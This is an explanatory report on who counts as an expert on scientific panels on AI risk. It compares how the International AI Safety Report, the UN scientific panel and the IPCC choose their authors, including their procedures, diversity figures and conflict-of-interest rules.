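# Who counts as an expert in scientific panels on AI risk

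## What scientific panels on AI do, and what "expert" can mean

Scientific panels on AI risk are groups of appointed experts who review research on artificial intelligence and tell governments what researchers know, what they are unsure of and where they disagree. Governments rely mainly on two. The International AI Safety Report, which the British government began after a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, covers general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task, such as large language models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, or UN scientific panel, covers AI's opportunities and impacts as well as its risks, but not military uses. The founders of both looked to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as an example. Its volunteer authors assess climate research for governments.

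People disagree about who should sit on such a panel, and most of the competing views came up when the UN chose members for its own. An open call in autumn 2025 drew over 2,600 applications from more than 140 countries, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel. The Secretary-General recommended 40 of the applicants, and in February 2026 the General Assembly appointed them to assess the evidence on AI for every government. The United States asked for a recorded vote. The list passed by 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*.

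Before the panel had written anything, the American delegate called it an overreach of the UN's mandate and, as the Inquirer reported, complained of "the nontransparent way" the UN had picked its members. Ukraine objected to the expert Russia had nominated. By Ukraine's account he manages a leading state-owned bank, which suggested a conflict of interest, meaning a tie that could bias an expert's judgement or appear to. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 developing countries and China, asked that developing countries be fairly included in shaping AI governance. Mexico thought the list of members was well balanced between disciplines and regions. Britain urged the members to agree on how they would use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those rules.

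### Assessment, research, advice and regulation

These panels write scientific assessments. The United Nations General Assembly's resolution *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) calls for its panel to work by "synthesizing and analysing existing research" and to produce one summary report a year that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". This wording rules out original research and policy prescriptions.

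Assessors review existing research and judge how reliable it is, rather than running their own experiments. In climate science, they can rely on peer review for much of that judgement. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) explain in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* that this is harder for AI, because the field moves so fast that researchers often publish important work without peer review, and because companies keep much of the best data on their systems private. The people who write an AI assessment therefore have more discretion over what counts as evidence, which is one reason it matters who they are.

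Assessors also do not regulate. The UN scientific panel cannot set rules or enforce standards. It also cannot recommend policies, unlike the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI, a temporary group that advised the Secretary-General in 2023 and 2024 on which institutions to create. Pouget and colleagues give the usual reason for this restriction, which is that authors keep their scientific credibility and avoid some political fights when they address policymakers' questions without telling them what to do. They also argue that a shared scientific understanding has been necessary for international cooperation on climate, biodiversity and radiation, but does not guarantee it.

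An assessment that makes no recommendations is still not neutral in every respect, because someone has to choose its subject and tone. The interim International AI Safety Report of May 2024 covered only the risks of advanced general-purpose systems, so it left out recommendation algorithms and facial recognition, which already affect many people. Ireland's representative among its advisers recorded a dissent, calling its general tone "excessively negative".

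### Who does what

An expert can hold any of several jobs in an assessment, and some have much more power than others. The table shows who held these jobs in the two AI bodies when those bodies began. It draws on Pouget and colleagues, a UK government policy paper and the United Nations' account of its panel.

| Role | Task | International AI Safety Report, first edition | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|
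| Commissioner | Orders the assessment and sets its scope | UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | UN General Assembly |
| Chair | Leads the work | Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher and Turing Award winner | Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate |
| Author | Reviews the research and drafts the text | A writing group drawn from AI and related fields | The 40 members |
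| Adviser | Offers knowledge and opinion | Senior advisers from universities, civil society, industry and government | Outside experts, informally |
| Reviewer | Comments on drafts | Expert Advisory Panel, with representatives of 30 countries, the EU and the UN | No UN review or approval of findings |
| Secretariat | Organises and supports the work | UK AI Safety Institute | UN technology office, with staff from two UN agencies |

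The British government gave the chair of the first International AI Safety Report full editorial control. The countries' representatives on the Expert Advisory Panel could comment and dissent but not overrule him. Government reviewers of the IPCC's summaries have far more power, since they approve the text line by line. Governments have an intermediate level of power over the UN's committee on atomic radiation, since they supply it with data and review its drafts but do not approve them.

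The secretariat may be more important than it looks in the table. Pouget and colleagues thought that the technical knowledge of staff at the UK AI Safety Institute significantly helped the first report, and doubted that the UN could match it. A seat among the advisers is worth much less than one in the writing group, so a complaint that a panel leaves out some group needs to specify the job.

### The idea of an "IPCC for AI"

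The comparison with the climate panel became popular within about two weeks in October 2023. On 19 October, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, published *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (2023). They wanted computer scientists and researchers to staff and lead the new body instead of diplomats and political appointees. They expected it to avoid conflicts of interest by doing no primary research and making no policy proposals. IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Chief Believes AI Risk Is Similar To Climate Crisis* reported that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wanted something similar.

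A week later Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, put forward a different version. In the UK government's *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), he proposed a "truly global expert panel" nominated by the countries and organisations at the Bletchley summit. The next day, *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety*, by Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues (2023), described a third. The colleagues included Schmidt and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. The proposal called for talent from companies, universities, government and civil society to produce analysis free of commercial bias while respecting companies' intellectual property. At the summit, Sunak announced in his *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023) that every country present had committed to nominate experts and that Bengio would chair the first report.

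Suleyman, Schmidt and Sunak all invoked the IPCC, but they borrowed different parts of it. Suleyman and Schmidt kept its review of existing science but left out governments, although government approval is much of what makes the IPCC intergovernmental. Sunak kept a role for governments in nominating people.

The UN's panel began as a recommendation from its High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of 39 people from 33 countries (United Nations, *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*). The body's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), recommended a panel of 30 to 50 unpaid members, some nominated by states and some by themselves, with a mix of disciplines, regions and genders. The body was worried that fundamental AI research had moved into private companies, where financial interests might steer it, and that many countries were excluded from AI governance.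 It examined seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN and found that 118 countries belonged to none of them. It took inspiration from the IPCC but advised against copying it directly.

UN member states agreed in September 2024 to create a scientific panel on AI, and the General Assembly settled its terms in August 2025 (CADE, *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*, 2025). A month before the 2024 agreement, Pouget and colleagues had wanted to split the work. The UN would run a broad, slower process in which states helped to write the text, as in the IPCC, while independent scientists elsewhere produced a quick annual report on advanced AI. The UN panel has the breadth that Pouget and colleagues wanted, but not the joint drafting. Governments appoint its members and hear from the co-chairs up to twice a year, but have no vote on the findings.

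### Four senses of "expert"

All of these plans called for experts, but none needed to settle what an expert is. The most useful vocabulary for the question comes from *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, by the sociologists of science Collins and Evans (2002). *Contributory expertise* is enough knowledge of a field to add to it. *Interactional expertise* is enough to hold an interesting conversation with the people who do the work, and to analyse what they do, without being able to do it oneself. The distinction comes from Collins and Evans's own field, where a sociologist who spends years among physicists may learn to follow their arguments and still never contribute to the physics. On an AI panel, someone who designs tests of language models has contributory expertise in testing, while a lawyer who has read the testing literature closely enough to question its methods has interactional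 expertise.

Contributory expertise is narrow. Collins and Evans observe that in a live scientific controversy, the work of perhaps a dozen people, or half a dozen research groups, may bear directly on the question. Other scientists learn of the dispute from summaries and tend to become certain sooner than the specialists do. Collins and Evans conclude that scientists speaking outside their specialism have no more authority than other citizens. By that reasoning, a machine-learning researcher has no special authority on how employers will respond to automation, and a labour economist has none on whether a model can deceive its testers.

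People can also gain expertise from experience, without any certificate. The standard example is the sheep farmers of Cumbria, in north-west England, where radioactive fallout from the 1986 Chernobyl accident contaminated the hills. The sociologist Brian Wynne found that the farmers knew a great deal about how their sheep grazed and how rainwater moved over the hills. This knowledge was relevant to limiting the damage, but government scientists were reluctant to listen. Collins and Evans class the farmers as contributory experts who in some respects knew more than the scientists. But they distinguish sharply between having expertise and having a stake. A worker who may lose her job to an AI system has a political claim to be heard, and she is also an expert in their sense if she knows something specific about how the system performs at work that researchers have missed.

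A fourth way to recognise an expert is by results. Collins and Evans mention that outsiders who cannot follow a speaker's science can use a history of unreliable claims to judge the speaker. For AI, the natural measure would be a record of accurate forecasts, since governments mostly want to know what is coming. But *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* (2009), a set of reading notes on the sociologists' later book, points out that judging by track record excludes people who are new to the debate, just as judging by credentials excludes people who have none.

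A panel usually needs several of these kinds of people, and someone has to combine what they know. Collins and Evans argue that only one side needs interactional expertise in the other's field, and that this side must take responsibility for the combining. The government scientists could have learned from the farmers without the farmers learning radiation science. Collins and Evans say that translating between two groups takes a grasp of both fields and also skills like those of a journalist or teacher. This is one argument for having a journalist as co-chair. They were less hopeful that interactional expertise would give the public a way to take part, and *Expertise revisited II*, a later paper from the same research programme, holds that citizens only rarely bring it to a technical dispute.

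An appointing government most needs help deciding which fields are relevant to a decision and which experts to trust. The scheme does not show how to do either, as a reviewer in American Scientist objected. Collins and Evans had largely conceded the first point, admitting that they had very little to say about how to choose between fields. With AI risk, most of the argument is about that choice. Governments also have to make it early, because politics moves faster than scientific agreement and they must name their experts before anyone knows who was right.

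### Credibility, legitimacy and relevance

If nobody can yet check a panel's conclusions against events, readers have to judge the panel in other ways. *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002) proposed three standards that scholars of assessments still use, and *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003) brought them to a wider readership. Information has *credibility* if its audience finds it scientifically plausible and technically adequate. It has *legitimacy* if the audience thinks the process that produced it was fair and unbiased, with due regard for different interests and circumstances. It has *relevance*, which the 2002 paper calls salience, if it bears on decisions the audience faces.

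Each audience judges all three standards for itself, so one report can be credible in Washington and not in Nairobi. Cash and colleagues also found that strength on two standards does not make up for failure on the third. For instance, the Global Biodiversity Assessment of the 1990s addressed questions of little interest to the governments it was meant to serve, and they largely ignored it.

The standards can conflict, and the early IPCC is the example closest to the AI panels. Its founders gave priority to credibility, through peer review and rigorous vetting of participants. But the selection process came to look unfair to participants from developing countries, who questioned the shortage of scientists and perspectives from their part of the world. If a panel instead widens its membership to look fair, people may suspect that politics has tainted the science. Cash and colleagues did not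 think this conflict was inevitable. Scientists from developing countries can make an assessment more credible and relevant, as well as more legitimate, if they bring knowledge that it lacked.

Some people think AI researchers should lead the AI panels, because those who build and test these systems are best placed to judge what they can do and how good the evidence is. Others want more social scientists, lawyers and people already affected by AI, since much of the harm arises in workplaces, courts and public services that AI researchers do not study. Many governments, especially in developing countries, want every region to have seats and governments to have a say in who fills them, so that countries will trust and use the findings. People also disagree about ties to AI companies. Some would exclude anyone with a financial interest in the conclusions, while others reply that the companies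 employ many of the people who know the most.

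## How the IPCC chooses its authors, and what its critics found

The IPCC has been choosing experts since 1988, far longer than either AI panel. The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded it, and 195 governments now belong to it. Its authors work in three groups and complete a full assessment of climate research every five to seven years. Working Group I covers the physical science of climate change, Working Group II covers its impacts and how people can adapt, and Working Group III covers mitigation, which means limiting climate change, chiefly by cutting emissions. This structure gives ecologists, economists and engineers whole volumes to write, so the IPCC has some mix of disciplines before anyone picks an author.

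Scholars who studied the IPCC's choices have found that rich, English-speaking countries supply a disproportionate share of the authors, and that a small group of experienced and much-cited authors has more influence than the rest. The IPCC has made a good deal of progress on the first problem, but better appointments do not necessarily solve the second.

### From outline to author team

The IPCC settles a report's outline first, then looks for authors who fit the chapters. Under its procedures (IPCC, 2013), a scoping meeting of experts drafts the outline, and the member governments then agree the report's scope, chapters, schedule and budget. In 2025 the leaders of Working Group II matched a list of areas of expertise to the agreed outline and used it to choose their teams, according to the IPCC's *Report by Working Group II* (2025). A subject that governments keep out of the outline is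 therefore less likely to get its own specialists.

Governments try to keep some subjects out of IPCC reports. *Governmental Approval*, a study of how states handle IPCC texts, describes how oil-producing countries opposed terms such as "fossil fuel" to draw attention away from the main causes of climate change. Authors still have a lot of freedom in how they treat each topic once governments have settled the outline. Governments agreed the outlines for the seventh assessment in Hangzhou, China, in February 2025, more than 30 hours after the meeting was due to end, according to IISD's *IPCC Agrees Working Group Report Outlines, No Decision on Delivery Timeline*.

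Governments and observer organisations then nominate candidates. Each government has a focal point, often its environment ministry or weather service. Scientists put themselves forward to this office or are suggested by someone else, and the office sends a subset of the names to the IPCC (Tandon, 2025, *IPCC's seventh assessment has record-high representation from global south*). Observer organisations are bodies with relevant expertise that the IPCC has admitted to its meetings. In 2025 nominations were open for about six weeks, and the working groups held almost 20 webinars to attract new people, with sessions for small islands, most regions of Africa and Indigenous peoples.

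Governments elect a bureau of co-chairs and vice-chairs for each working group, and the bureau chooses the authors. It can also pick experts whom nobody nominated, if it knows them through their publications. Governments nominate most of the candidates, but no government can appoint a particular author.

Working Group II had 1,541 nominees for its part of the seventh assessment. Each bureau member marked 60 of them, and the marked names formed a long list. The co-chairs used the list to propose chapter leaders and then whole teams, returning to the other nominees where a team lacked a skill or a region. The rest of the bureau pointed out gaps and overlaps, and everyone met in Geneva for two days to settle the final teams. Working Group I followed a similar process but began with 15 names per chapter. The IPCC's *Report by Working Group I* (2025) gives the timetable. In Working Group III,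 the bureau members ranked the nominees independently.

Under the rules, the bureaus should aim for teams that reflect the range of scientific, technical and socio-economic views and expertise. Teams should also represent different regions, with at least one author and normally two or more from developing countries, mix newcomers with people who have served before, and balance men and women. The rules set no minimum for any discipline and no regional quotas like those the UN's biodiversity panel uses. Each bureau must report to the governments on how far it met the aims.

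The IPCC usually chooses two or three coordinating lead authors to run each chapter's team, and lead authors to write the sections. Both ranks share responsibility for what the chapter says. They can recruit contributing authors, who supply text, graphs or data and number many hundreds across a full assessment. Each chapter also has two to four review editors. They don't write any of the text, but they check that the authors have dealt properly with reviewers' comments and that the text reflects real controversies. Lead authors must also record views they cannot reconcile with the consensus, provided these are scientifically or technically valid.

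### The official figures

The table compares the last three assessments. Most of the figures for the fifth and sixth come from the IPCC's announcement of the sixth assessment's authors, and those for the seventh come from IPCC (2025). The number of nominations for the fifth comes from an IPCC factsheet (2021). The share of newcomers in the seventh is calculated by adding up the counts in the three working groups' progress reports, including the IPCC's *Report by Working Group III* (2025).

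| | Fifth assessment | Sixth assessment | Seventh assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominations | 3,598 | 2,858 | 3,771 |
| Authors and review editors chosen | 829 | 721 | 664 |
| Women | 21% | 33% | 46% |
| From developing countries and economies in transition | 37% | 44% | 51% |
| New to the IPCC | 68% | 53% | 62% |

The change since the first report, in 1990, is larger still. Fewer than 10% of its roughly 100 authors were women, and fewer than 20% came from institutions in the Global South, according to Carbon Brief's *How the diversity of IPCC authors has changed over three decades*. Working Group I had no women. In a progress report, the IPCC (2025) acknowledges that its gender team still sees an imbalance among authors within some regions.

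According to the working groups' reports, women made up 32% of Working Group I's nominees for the seventh assessment and 43% of those chosen. In Working Group II the figures were 44% and 52%. The bureaus clearly helped raise the share of women. They had much less effect on the overall share from developing countries and economies in transition, which depended mostly on who submitted nominations. That share went from 48% of nominees to 46% of those chosen in Working Group I, and from 51% to 56% in Working Group II.

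Within that total, Working Group II selected 44 of its 191 African nominees, or 23%, but only 32 of its 362 Asian nominees, or 9%. The IPCC does not explain the difference. One reason may be its rule that chapters about a region should draw on experts from that region, which would help a region with few nominees.

Nominees who had served before were more likely than newcomers to get a place in two of the three Working Groups. In Working Group I, about 43% of them got a place, compared with 14% of newcomers. In Working Group II, the figures were 33% and 13%. In Working Group III, newcomers were slightly more likely to get a place.

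The share of authors from developing countries also depends on whether one counts by citizenship or by place of work. Tandon found that half of the seventh assessment's authors are citizens of countries in the Global South, but only 42% work there. The 42% is a record for an IPCC assessment. Nobody can tell whether the citizenship share is also a record, because not all earlier reports list their authors' citizenship. Fifty-nine authors work in Britain, more than in any other country, and 28 of them are citizens of other countries, including Kenya, Chile and Spain. IPCC scientists told Carbon Brief that people from the Global South often find it easier to apply through an institution in the North. The nomination system encourages this. *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports* (Crippa and Bayer, 2026) notes, for instance, that the British focal point supports experts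 who work mainly at British institutions and refers British citizens abroad to their host country. A Kenyan climatologist in London may know a lot about Kenya, but Kenya's research institutions gain less from that person's seat than they would if one of their own researchers held it.

### Which countries and fields supply authors

*Who Participates in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and Why* (Kandlikar and Zerriffi, 2011) is the broadest count of national participation. It covers 4,394 authorships in the first four assessments, from 1990 to 2007. Europeans and North Americans held more than 75% of them. About 45% of countries had never had an author, and all of these were outside Annex 1, the climate treaty's list of industrialised countries.

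The study also used a regression, in which income per head, population, higher education and the use of English were all associated with having more authors. Outside Annex 1, English-speaking countries had 2.5 times the participation of the others. The small islands of Oceania, some of which rising seas may make uninhabitable, were the most under-represented region. African countries had more authors than expected from their wealth and population, and South American and Asian countries had fewer.

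Kandlikar and Zerriffi thought these gaps partly reflected scientific capacity, which changes slowly. *Actors, activities, and forms of authority in the IPCC* describes scholars as still divided. Some hold the panel responsible, while others point to national income and research spending, which it cannot change. The IPCC's own remedies are modest. ICTP's *Global Climate Excellence* reports that 57 early-career scientists from developing countries and economies in transition are helping the chapter teams for the seventh assessment, mostly with technical and coordination work. They are not authors, but the experience may make them stronger candidates next time.

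Choosing authors from more countries may also add less variety than it seems to. *Patterns of authorship in the IPCC Working Group III report* (2015), by Esteve Corbera and colleagues, traced where the fifth assessment's mitigation authors had studied and worked. American and British institutions had trained more of them than any others, including many who formally represented other countries. Economists, engineers, physicists and other natural scientists were central, and scholars from the humanities barely took part. Corbera and his colleagues doubted that adding authors from more countries would by itself widen the range of viewpoints if the newcomers had attended the same graduate schools. Their doubt is reasonable but untested, because the study did not compare what authors with different training wrote.

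Part of the cause lies outside the selection process. In *Who writes international climate change reports?*, Corbera observes that people press the IPCC to cite mostly peer-reviewed journals and also to include more non-Western and Indigenous knowledge, much of which those journals do not publish. He thinks it cannot do both adequately. He also says his study does not challenge the authors' professionalism or the validity of the report's messages.

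### Whose work and voice prevail

Some authors can have more say than others even when the list of names is balanced. Hughes and Paterson (2017), in *Narrowing the climate field*, studied the 279 people who wrote the fifth assessment's mitigation report. They counted how often the report cited each author's papers, mapped who had written papers with whom, and surveyed the authors, of whom 62 replied.

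Thirty-eight authors accounted for 53% of all the report's citations to its own authors, while 71 had no papers cited, or only earlier IPCC reports. Among authors from the South, 49% had no citations, compared with 12% of those from the North. Three of the 35 coordinating lead authors had no citations, and all three were from the South.

Hughes and Paterson then looked at a core group of 44 people, made up of those whom the report cited most and those with the most central positions in the network of co-authors. Thirty-nine were men, 27 were European and 17 were economists. By the IPCC's count, 73% of the whole assessment's authors were new. In the core group only 32% were. (The IPCC later gave 68% for the whole assessment, which makes no difference to the contrast.)

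Veterans know the procedure and many of the people in the room. They also know that organisers encourage authors to publish papers that fill gaps in the literature in time for the next report. The report cited 73 papers by Detlef van Vuuren, a lead author of the previous assessment, and 93% of them had been published since that assessment. Some authors from the South said in the survey that they felt "alone", or that the most eminent members "mainly talked among themselves".

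These results do not prove that the core group distorted the report. A panel that recruits leading researchers will cite them often, and some of the uncited authors may have been chosen for their practical experience or knowledge of a region. The citation counts may also have missed papers in languages other than English. Only 23% of the authors whom Hughes and Paterson approached answered the survey, and those with a complaint may have been more likely to respond. But the citation counts do not depend on the survey, and they show that the authors whose papers made up much of the evidence were also judging it. A chapter team has a hard time questioning a method that its most experienced members developed and know better than anyone else on the team.

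Nationality can also affect the text through the comments that governments make on drafts. Crippa and Bayer examined 4,954 government comments on the draft summary of the sixth assessment's mitigation report. For about 3,600 of them, they could identify the passage at issue and who wrote the chapters behind it. They tested whether authors more often accepted comments from the country where they worked. Their statistical model allowed for some governments writing better comments in general and some passages attracting more changes.

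Authors acted on 31% of the comments overall, and were more likely to do so when academics from the commenting country made up more of the team. On one passage about energy demand, British academics made up 12% of the responsible authors, which raised the chance that a British comment was acted on by about nine percentage points. In the model, the chance that authors acted on a government's comment rose from 43% when the team had no academics from that country to 63% when they made up about a third of it. The effect was weaker for authors in general research institutes and close to zero for authors outside research, some of whom worked for governments.

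Crippa and Bayer therefore doubt that governments pressure authors directly. They suspect that authors respond to career incentives, since a government can offer prestigious appointments and fund the research areas that an IPCC report highlights. The data also fit another explanation, which is that a country with many scientists in a field may write especially good comments on that field. The model adjusts only for the average quality of a country's comments.

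An experiment in the same study did not reproduce the effect. Crippa and Bayer showed 167 past authors six invented statements with invented government comments, and randomly varied the country named as the source of each comment. Academics did not favour their own governments. The sample was too small to detect a modest effect, and Crippa and Bayer suggest that authors are more partial in real reviews, where they decide as a team and can cite the underlying report to justify a change. But they had predicted favouritism before running the experiment, so this explanation needs a separate test.

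### The 2010 review and authors from oil companies

In 2010, after mistakes were found in the IPCC's fourth assessment, the UN and the IPCC asked the InterAcademy Council, an association of the world's science academies, to review the panel's procedures. They also asked it to consider the difficulty of combining physical, natural, social and economic sciences. The reviewers found that the IPCC had no conflict-of-interest policy and recommended one, which governments adopted in 2011. At a meeting in Kampala that November, the IPCC (2011) also revised its rules for expert review, for selecting workshop participants and for the sessions that approve summaries.

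The IPCC's conflict-of-interest policy covers professional, financial and other interests that could significantly impair an expert's objectivity or give someone an unfair advantage, but not strong scientific opinions. The IPCC relies on a mix of people in each team to offset those opinions, and uses disclosure and checks to manage conflicts of interest. It applied the disclosure and checks to every author in the seventh assessment.

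The checks do not keep out people who work for companies with a stake in the findings. The 2021 factsheet says that experts from industry and non-profit organisations can "bring a valuable perspective to the assessment". In the sixth assessment's mitigation group, about 14 authors (6%) worked in the private sector, for employers including Saudi Aramco, Chevron and Toyota. Tandon found that the seventh assessment's authors include an Aramco employee and five people from a petroleum research centre in Saudi Arabia.

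Defenders of such appointments can point out that oil company employees know things about drilling, refining and carbon storage that few academics do. Each such author also shares a chapter with ten to twenty others, and review editors and hundreds of outside reviewers examine the work. The objection is that Aramco's income depends on demand for oil, and the mitigation report is about how to reduce that demand. A disclosure form reveals this interest but does not remove it. Company employees could supply the same technical knowledge by reviewing the report, which would give them less say over the text than writing it. The studies of authorship do not settle the matter. Crippa and Bayer found no sign that authors from outside research favoured their home governments, but they did not test whether company employees favoured their employers.

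### American authors without their government

The United States supplied 74 of the sixth assessment's 721 authors, more than any other country. In February 2025 President Trump pulled the American delegation out of the Hangzhou meeting. He also ordered scientists at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and the Global Change Research Program to stop their IPCC work, according to a report that Tandon cites. A contract for American staff who supported Working Group III ended that month, just before nominations opened.

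The government's focal point was no longer a reliable route for nominations, but the rules allowed others. An alliance of American universities with observer status held its own call for nominations. The seventh assessment has 55 American authors, more than any country except Britain. Federal scientists have nearly disappeared from the list, though. The oceanic administration had eight authors in the sixth assessment and has one in the seventh, who is listed as having retired in April 2025. The second nomination route let university scientists take part after their government lost interest, but it could not help federal scientists whose employer had told them to stop participating.

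### Where the model fits AI badly

The IPCC is slow. Its seventh cycle began in July 2023, and the authors first met in December 2025. The working groups' reports should start to appear in mid-2028, and the final synthesis is due in late 2029. Governments failed to agree on this timetable when they met in October 2025, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025). Some wanted the reports in time for the 2028 review of progress under the Paris Agreement, and others wanted longer to comment on drafts. Smaller special reports are quicker. The 97 experts whom the IPCC chose for its report on cities first met in March 2025, and governments are due to approve the report two years later.

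An AI panel that followed the IPCC's main timetable would publish almost three years after picking its authors. Many of the systems it described would be obsolete by then, and it might lack experts on problems that had since become urgent. A shorter cycle would let a panel change its membership as the field changed, but it would leave less time for the rounds of review that partly make up for an unbalanced team. Each round of government review at the IPCC lasts at least eight weeks.

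The AI literature also differs from the climate literature in that much of it skips peer review. IPCC authors give priority to peer-reviewed work. They may use reports from governments and companies if they check the quality, but the rules exclude blogs and personal communications, and reviewers can ask to see any source that is not public. An AI panel that applied these rules strictly would miss some of the best evidence. If it relaxed them, it would depend more on members who could judge unreviewed work, and perhaps on members with access to private data, who are likely to have ties to AI companies.

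The IPCC also has many more seats than the UN's 40-member panel. With 664 authors and review editors in three groups, it can appoint a soil scientist, a transport economist and an Indigenous knowledge holder without leaving out a climate modeller. Each member of the UN panel has to represent a much wider range of expertise.

The largest difference is in the power of governments. IPCC governments accept the long chapters as a whole, and the lead authors remain responsible for the content. But governments approve each working group's summary for policymakers line by line, in a session where authors make sure that the wording stays consistent with the chapters. Ministers and journalists mostly read these summaries, and *Politics of Approval* describes the session as where political struggle in the IPCC is most visible. Before the session on the sixth assessment's mitigation summary, its authors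 had already worked more than 1,000 government comments into a draft of about 40 pages. In Crippa and Bayer's survey of past authors, only 10% regarded these summaries as purely scientific.

Governments that have agreed to every sentence of an IPCC summary find it harder to dismiss the report later. For AI, the same procedure would let governments negotiate each sentence about the risks of systems that their own companies build. The UN panel's founders gave up the commitment that comes from this approval, so the panel's authority depends more on the choice of members than the IPCC's does.

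## How the International AI Safety Report chooses its writers and advisers

Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, picks its writers and makes the final decisions about its text. This gives him more power than anyone has at the IPCC. As host of the Bletchley summit, the British government commissioned him, but it does not explain in its published rules how it chose him. Other governments each nominate one person to a panel that comments on drafts.

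### What the chair decides

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the procedures. The chair makes the final decision on the report's scope, writers and wording, and appoints the senior advisers. The writers should come "from a range of backgrounds and areas of expertise" and hold a breadth of views, but the rules are no more specific.

A secretariat recruits the writers and advises Bengio on the mix of writers. It is split between the UK AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, and Mila, the Quebec research institute where Bengio is based. British officials and Bengio's colleagues therefore help assemble the team, though he makes the choice. Britain has agreed with the other countries to keep providing the secretariat until they settle on a permanent international home for it.

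The rules do not explain how Bengio should find candidates. They include no open call, nomination process for writers, fixed terms, or targets for fields, regions or gender. They also do not mention the reviewers from companies and civil society who joined for the 2025 edition, so no published rule covers who picks them. The rules do call for transparency about contributors' interests, but the contributor lists give little more than each person's employer. Outsiders also do not know whom Bengio considered and passed over, whereas at the IPCC they can compare the people chosen with the people nominated.

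It is also unclear which procedures applied to the 2026 edition. The British government wrote the procedures for the first two editions and intended to review them before any later edition. According to the change log of the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024), officials updated the list of panel members in July 2025 but recorded no change to the procedures.

### The writers and senior advisers

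Three editions have come out: the interim one, by Bengio (2024), *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*; the first full one, by Bengio (2025), *International AI Safety Report*; and the second full one, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). The table counts everyone listed in these editions as a writer or writing lead, but not the chair or the advisers. It uses the employer given in the edition and places each writer in the country where that employer is based. Because the lists do not give fields, the row for computer scientists is a judgement based on each person's main research, and a few people could be classified either way.

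| | 2024 interim | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Writers** | 17 | 30 | 33 |
| AI researchers and other computer scientists (approximate) | 12 | 16 | 10 |
| **Employer** | | | |
| University or academic research institute | 11 | 20 | 18 |
| Think tank or other research or civil society organisation | 6 | 9 | 12 |
| Government agency | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Independent | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **Country of workplace** | | | |
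| United States | 10 | 16 | 11 |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 5 | 11 |
| Rest of Europe | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Canada | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| China, including Hong Kong | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Not assigned | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Computer scientists made up a clear majority of the writing group in 2024 but a minority by 2026. Most of the people who replaced them study AI policy, governance or forecasting, so the group still has few labour economists, lawyers or sociologists who made their careers outside AI. Counting members by discipline alone would not show this, because someone with a philosophy degree who has spent years on AI governance may share more assumptions with a machine-learning researcher than with other philosophers.

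American and British institutions employed about two-thirds of each edition's writers, but the American share fell from 59% to 33% while the British share rose from 6% to 33%. No edition had a writer from an institution based in Africa, Latin America or South Asia, whereas many IPCC authors work in the Global South.

All 17 writers of the interim edition also wrote for the 2025 edition. Only four of them wrote for the 2026 edition, and 20 of its 33 writers had not worked on either earlier edition. Daniel Privitera and Sören Mindermann, who had led the writing in 2025, became advisers to the chair. Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl took over as lead writers.

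Bengio has appointed some critics of AI safety research. Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, who wrote for the 2025 and 2026 editions, and his colleague Arvind Narayanan, who has been a senior adviser throughout, have argued that AI is a normal technology and that its effects will spread slowly. Deborah Raji of Berkeley, who wrote for the first two editions, has argued that safety researchers neglect the failures of systems already in use. These appointments are evidence that Bengio did not choose only people who share his worries about catastrophe. The editions do not attribute passages to individual writers, so it is hard to tell how much the critics changed.

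The senior advisers are generally more eminent than the writers, several of whom were still doctoral students in 2025. There were 26 advisers in 2024, 32 in 2025 and 24 in 2026. Most are computer scientists, among them Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, but the group has also included the sociologist Alondra Nelson, the political scientist Helen Margetts and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, who heads research at the International Monetary Fund, advised on the first two editions. Daron Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, advised on the last two and was the only economist in the group in 2026.

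The advisers' job may have shrunk. Under the 2024 rules, they give the writers "direction, advice, and support". Bengio and colleagues' account of the 2026 process lists them among the reviewers of a consolidated draft, along with government nominees, companies and civil society groups.

### How scope affects the choice of writers

Bengio limited the report to general-purpose AI because it had advanced especially fast and researchers had studied its risks less. In a note to the interim edition, he wrote that he was confident this was right, but conceded that AI systems vary so much that any boundary is hard to draw.

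He narrowed the scope again for 2026, to "emerging risks" at the frontier of what AI can do. The report dropped its separate 2025 sections on bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm. He said that careful analysis is most valuable where uncertainty is high, and that a narrower report would complement the UN panel's broader one. He mentioned "extensive consultation" on the change but did not name whom he consulted.

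Some writers left when their topics were dropped. According to MIT Media Lab's *International AI Safety Report*, Tobin South led the 2025 edition's sections on privacy and Shayne Longpre led the section on copyright. Neither wrote for the 2026 edition. In these cases the choice of topics probably determined the choice of writers, as it does at the IPCC, although Bengio decides both for this report.

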